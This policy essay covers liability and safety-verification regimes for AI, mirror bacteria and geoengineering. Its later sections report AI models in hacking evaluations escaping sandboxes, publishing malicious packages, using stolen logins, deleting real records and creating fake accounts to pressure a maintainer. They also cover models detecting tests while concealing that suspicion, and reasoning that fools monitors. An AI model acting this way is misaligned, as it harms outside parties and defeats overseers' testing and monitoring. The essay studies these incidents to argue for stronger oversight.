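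A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system lacked one of the three features, used little computing power, or was safe. A program that only predicts protein shapes would qualify because it is narrow. A highly capable chatbot that could only answer questions would also qualify, because it isn't autonomous. Leading AI agents in 2026 probably have all three features, so the scheme would push companies away from one of their main current products.

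Aguirre sees liability as a quick first step, and would also ban training runs above 10^27 operations and let judges halt dangerous projects before they do harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects treating lawsuits mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulators are ready. Aguirre has the better argument about extinction, and even Weil accepts that governments may have to approve models in advance if near misses are rare. For accidents a company could afford to pay for, though, strict liability has the advantage that nobody has to define superintelligence first.

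### Nuclear plants, satellites and modified organisms

Nuclear power has the most developed system of strict liability. Under the main international conventions, a plant's operator pays for an accident whether or not it was at fault, usually up to a fixed limit. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability and pools funds. Each plant carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute, for a total of roughly $16 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a similar way to share the cost of an AI disaster among developers.

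A liability cap helps an industry get insurance, but it lowers *A* in the deterrence formula. Weil therefore opposes a cap for AI, arguing that the nuclear cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims rather than prevent accidents.

Removing a cap on liability doesn't ensure that the company can pay. Japanese law set no limit on what the owner of the Fukushima plant had to pay after the 2011 disaster. The company had arranged cover of 120 billion yen, about 1% of the compensation it has since paid. The government had to finance most of the rest and took control of the company.

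The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes states liable, without proof of fault and without a cap, for damage their space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if a private company launched them. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

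A similar rule would give governments a reason to police their own AI companies and geoengineers. But a claims commission's decision under the convention is binding only if both states have agreed to be bound, so a powerful country could refuse to pay a much larger bill.

The closest treaty for synthetic biology is the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, in force since 2018. It covers damage to biodiversity from genetically modified organisms that cross borders. Authorities must require the operator to limit and repair the damage, or do the work themselves and recover the cost. The protocol leaves each country to decide whether victims can claim compensation without proving fault. The United States has not joined. If a mirror bacterium spread through the world's soils, nobody could repair the damage as the protocol requires.

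### European and American law

The new EU Product Liability Directive covers products, including software and AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective product must pay for deaths, injuries and damage to private property or data, even if it was careful. Claimants must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But courts can presume either point if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. National laws can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability.

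The directive would still leave large gaps in liability for an AI catastrophe. In countries that have not removed the defence, a company can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This may often be true of an AI system's unexpected behaviour. A model that escaped during training might also fall outside the rules, because nobody had yet put it on the market or into service.

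The Trump administration says existing American liability law would work better than new AI rules. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent does harm, or on how careful its developer must be. Even product liability is not always strict. *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains that, under influential 1998 guidance, judges decide claims about a product's design by comparing risks and benefits, a test closer to negligence than to strict liability.

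Members of Congress have proposed several changes:

- The AI LEAD Act, by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. But Bexis (2025) notes that its strict-liability claim still requires an "unreasonably dangerous" defect.
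- A bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators liable under civil and criminal law when AI agents hack computers, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
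- Another Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Hawley's bill would hold developers liable for "reckless" design, which is harder to prove than negligence. At a hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead. He also warned that prosecutors may struggle to use hacking laws against AI companies because those laws require proof of intent, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

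The Future of Life Institute's model bill goes furthest. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect if an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations caused a catastrophe, such as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. A company that released a model for anyone to download would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified it. But the bill's compute threshold would go out of date like the others.

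Some version of these proposals has a better chance of passing Congress in 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on AI liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could still veto them.

### Proving that spraying caused a drought

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the claimant still has to prove causation. Canada could show that the radioactive debris came from a Soviet satellite. An AI developer's logs may record what an agent did, and doctors could identify a mirror bacterium from a sample, though perhaps not the laboratory that made it. A drought itself would not reveal whether geoengineering caused it, because droughts also happen without geoengineering.

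Suppose a region has a 5% chance of a severe drought each year, and stratospheric spraying raises it to 8%. Spraying is then responsible for three in every eight severe droughts. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's act was more likely than not the cause, so farmers who sued over a drought would lose every case. They could win only if spraying more than doubled the risk, and climate models might not be able to show that, because their projections of regional rainfall differ.

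The operator would also argue that the region would have suffered more from global warming without the spraying. A court would have to decide whether to compare the actual weather with that of a hotter world without spraying, or with the climate before warming began. If several governments were spraying, the court would also have to divide liability among them.

Joshua Horton and David Keith, who study solar geoengineering, have suggested insurance that pays out automatically when a measurement such as rainfall crosses an agreed threshold. Caribbean governments already buy this kind of insurance against hurricanes. Farmers would receive money without having to prove what caused a drought. If each operator's contribution rose with the amount it sprayed, the scheme would also discourage large programmes, but only among governments willing to pay into it.

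## What verified safety protocols would require

The superintelligence statement, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" about safety. More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to CAIS, the research group that Hendrycks directs. But the statement does not assign anyone to certify that either condition has been met.

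Public support is the easier of the two to measure. A reader commenting on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a poll in which 64% of respondents wanted no superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Poll results vary with the wording and the news, however, and people in one country cannot consent on behalf of others who would share the risk. The obvious test for a national ban is a vote in the legislature, and the nearest equivalent for a global ban is a vote in the UN General Assembly, where governments vote rather than people.

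Governments could ask a panel like the IPCC whether scientists agree, but many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that want to build it. The panel would need their inside knowledge, yet they would have a financial interest in its answer. Governments also approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so under the same rules a government that wanted superintelligence could block an unwelcome finding.

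Scientists would also need some evidence to agree about, and a verified safety protocol is a procedure for producing it.

### The parts of a protocol

A regulator first has to state how much risk is acceptable. The developer then writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Independent testers get enough access to check the safety case. The burden of proof is on the developer, so inconclusive evidence counts against the project. Somebody must also have the power to refuse permission.

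American regulators kept thalidomide out of pharmacies because they could refuse to approve a drug until its maker showed that it was safe. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept rejecting the application because the company had not shown that the drug was safe. She did not have to prove that it was dangerous. In other countries, thousands of women who took it had babies with missing or shortened limbs.

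IDAIS scientists would put the same burden on AI developers, who could meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The Sanders and Casar bill would let a federal department refuse approval. The President of Finland and other leaders want mandatory testing, but testing alone would not stop a release.

Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. But safety cases can become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved.

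An AI developer can argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. The first claim is the simplest to test, but it gets harder to defend as models improve, and nobody could plausibly make it about a superintelligence. The developer of a superintelligence would have to show that people could contain it or that it was not inclined to do harm.

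### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

American regulators judge nuclear plants against a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Any single fault that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

Regulators derived the aviation figure from the accident rate at the time. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of those, so regulators allowed one system-related accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible faults that could each cause such an accident, and divided the allowance equally among them.

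Engineers test an aircraft's parts and calculate how often the whole will fail, rather than flying it for a billion hours before certifying it. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The method fails when the parts are not independent or an assumption is wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly counteract this, but two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

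Nuclear power has not met the American benchmark worldwide. Five cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Chernobyl, however, used a Soviet design that American regulators would not have licensed.

No American or European AI law sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The nearest precedent for a limit on extinction risk is from the Manhattan Project. The physicist Arthur Compton later recalled that he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. For today's eight billion people, that would mean 24,000 expected deaths, so even this limit is not obviously strict enough. Some researchers put the risk from AI at 10%, which is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

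### Why one in a million takes three million trials

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

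The last column below assumes that each trial takes ten hours and that the developer runs 10,000 copies of the system at once.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 340 years |

AI is unusual in that a company could run three million trials, but it would have to repeat them for each new version of the model. A failure rate of one in a million would also be poor protection for a widely used product, because a model given a million tasks a day could fail once a day.

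The trials must also be representative of real use. Three million trips around an empty car park would reveal little about how a self-driving car handles traffic.

### From a pause to graded containment at Asilomar

Biologists have already replaced one research pause with a protocol. In 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and several colleagues asked scientists to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA. According to *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023), scientists appear to have complied, although nobody had shown that the work was dangerous.

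In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA work under graded containment, with stricter laboratory precautions for riskier experiments. Researchers would also use weakened host organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments remained on hold, including ones with DNA from dangerous pathogens. The NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

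Critics object that the scientists regulated themselves. Only a few lawyers and one bioethicist attended, and Sundaram asks whether the participants were trying to prevent stricter rules from outside. The historian Charles Weiner complained that the meeting had treated recombinant DNA as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". The agenda left out gene therapy and biological warfare, and omitting warfare looks worse now that the Soviet FERMENT project is known.

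The public later had a say in one city, Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 its council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. After several months the panel let the work go ahead with extra safeguards. This is a rare real example of the "buy-in" called for in the superintelligence statement, though a city could consent only because the most likely accidents were local.

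### Models that broke out of their tests

AI developers contain a model during testing by running it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from outside systems. In the summer of 2026, it became clear that sandboxes were often not fully cut off.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later, and the company later found a fourth incident, from January. In each case, Anthropic had given a model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

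In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted some of the company's records.

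Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. In a later assessment, Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated that the model might misbehave this severely.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a separate incident in July. This time the testers had deliberately given the model, Mythos 5, internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Nobody was harmed. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, then added tighter internet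 controls and live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

These incidents also show how misleading unrepresentative trials can be. Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' work and found no incidents as severe beyond the four already known, which involved seven runs, or one in 69 million. But when Anthropic recreated the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Very few of the 481 million records can therefore have come from a situation like that exercise.

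Safeguards may also fail together. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught this behaviour in the company's tests, but another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would have badly underestimated the risk.

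### Models that suspect a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that simple detectors applied to the internals of one of Meta's models could distinguish test prompts from real use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions.

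The problem had grown by December 2026. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

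A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and it might behave the same way regardless. Anthropic has some evidence that awareness of a test does affect Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, a review of the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a particular choice. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimated whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

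If a model suspects that it is being tested in all but 4% of runs, a tester needs 75 million runs to get three million without suspicion. Those three million would not be a random sample, since something about them failed to arouse suspicion. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless in evaluations and act differently once in use.

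Misbehaviour in a test is still evidence that a model is unsafe, but testers are becoming less able to show that a model is safe. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends counting misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that everything is simulated.

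### Evaluators inside the companies

One answer is to examine how a company trains and supervises its models, as well as testing them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified.

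The first results were mixed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and it was free to publish that view. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Other scientists therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust, which is a poor basis for a scientific consensus.

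OpenAI announced a similar scheme in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it does not accept payment for its assessments, but companies supply the access it needs. Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to stop. Even they are not always enough, since Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its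 supervisors when it collapsed in 2023.

### What a mathematical proof can establish

A proof can cover every possible input without millions of trials. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years.

But a proof holds only if its assumptions do, and it cannot establish that the specification was the right one. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. Good behaviour would be much harder to specify for an AI model, because nobody has a mathematical definition of disempowering humanity. The models are also far too large for current verification methods. In 2017 Stanford researchers proved some properties of neural networks designed to prevent mid-air collisions, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons.

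In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed proving AI systems safe against a mathematical model of the world. This could work for an AI that controls a well-understood machine, but for one that deals with people and markets, the model would probably be the weakest part of the argument.

Proof is more useful for the sandbox than for the AI inside it. Engineers can prove that a piece of software never passes data to the outside. Such a proof could have prevented the Anthropic incidents only if it had also covered the network settings, because someone had left a connection open.

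### Anthropic's voluntary delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

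Few companies in such a competitive market would hold back their main product, and the embedded evaluators could report whether Anthropic does what it promised. But the company chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself whether the improvements are good enough. Nobody outside the company can refuse it permission to start in January. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, presumably in part because smaller-scale research continues.

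### Evidence for mirror life and planetary cooling

Biologists can run far more trials than AI developers, because each cell in a flask counts as a trial. In 2015 researchers at Harvard reported bacteria that could grow only when fed an artificial amino acid. None of 10^11 cells escaped this dependence. By the 3/*n* rule, the escape rate was therefore below about 3 in 10^11 per cell, with 95% confidence. But a litre of dense culture can hold 10^12 cells, so the result still allows for up to 30 escapes per litre, and even one escaped mirror bacterium might be too many.

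Running this test on a mirror bacterium would require making one first. The immune tests that Fady wants, and studies of whether ordinary bacteria could live on the few nutrients that have no mirror form, would be safer. These could show that mirror life is more dangerous than people think, or make it seem less dangerous, but they could not show that it is harmless to every crop, animal and soil organism. It is therefore hard to imagine a safety case that would justify releasing a mirror bacterium. A case for keeping one in a sealed laboratory would have to rely on containment, and laboratories have accidents far more often than once in a million years of operation.

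Planetary cooling can be tested on only one planet. For very small numbers of trials, the exact formula for the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), so one successful programme would leave a failure rate of up to 95% plausible. Large eruptions provide a few natural trials, but even if Agung in 1963, El Chichón in 1982 and Pinatubo in 1991 had all been harmless, the limit would fall only to 63%. In fact, Pinatubo damaged the ozone layer, and rainfall over land declined afterwards. The eruptions were also too brief to show what decades of spraying would do.

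A safety case for cooling the planet would have to combine climate models with small outdoor experiments and a gradual start, much like the graded containment agreed at Asilomar. An operator could begin with 0.1°C of cooling, when stopping would still do little harm, and let independent scientists decide whether to allow more. Rainfall varies so much from year to year that the scientists might need decades to detect a change in one region, but a government facing deadly heatwaves would want an answer within a few years.
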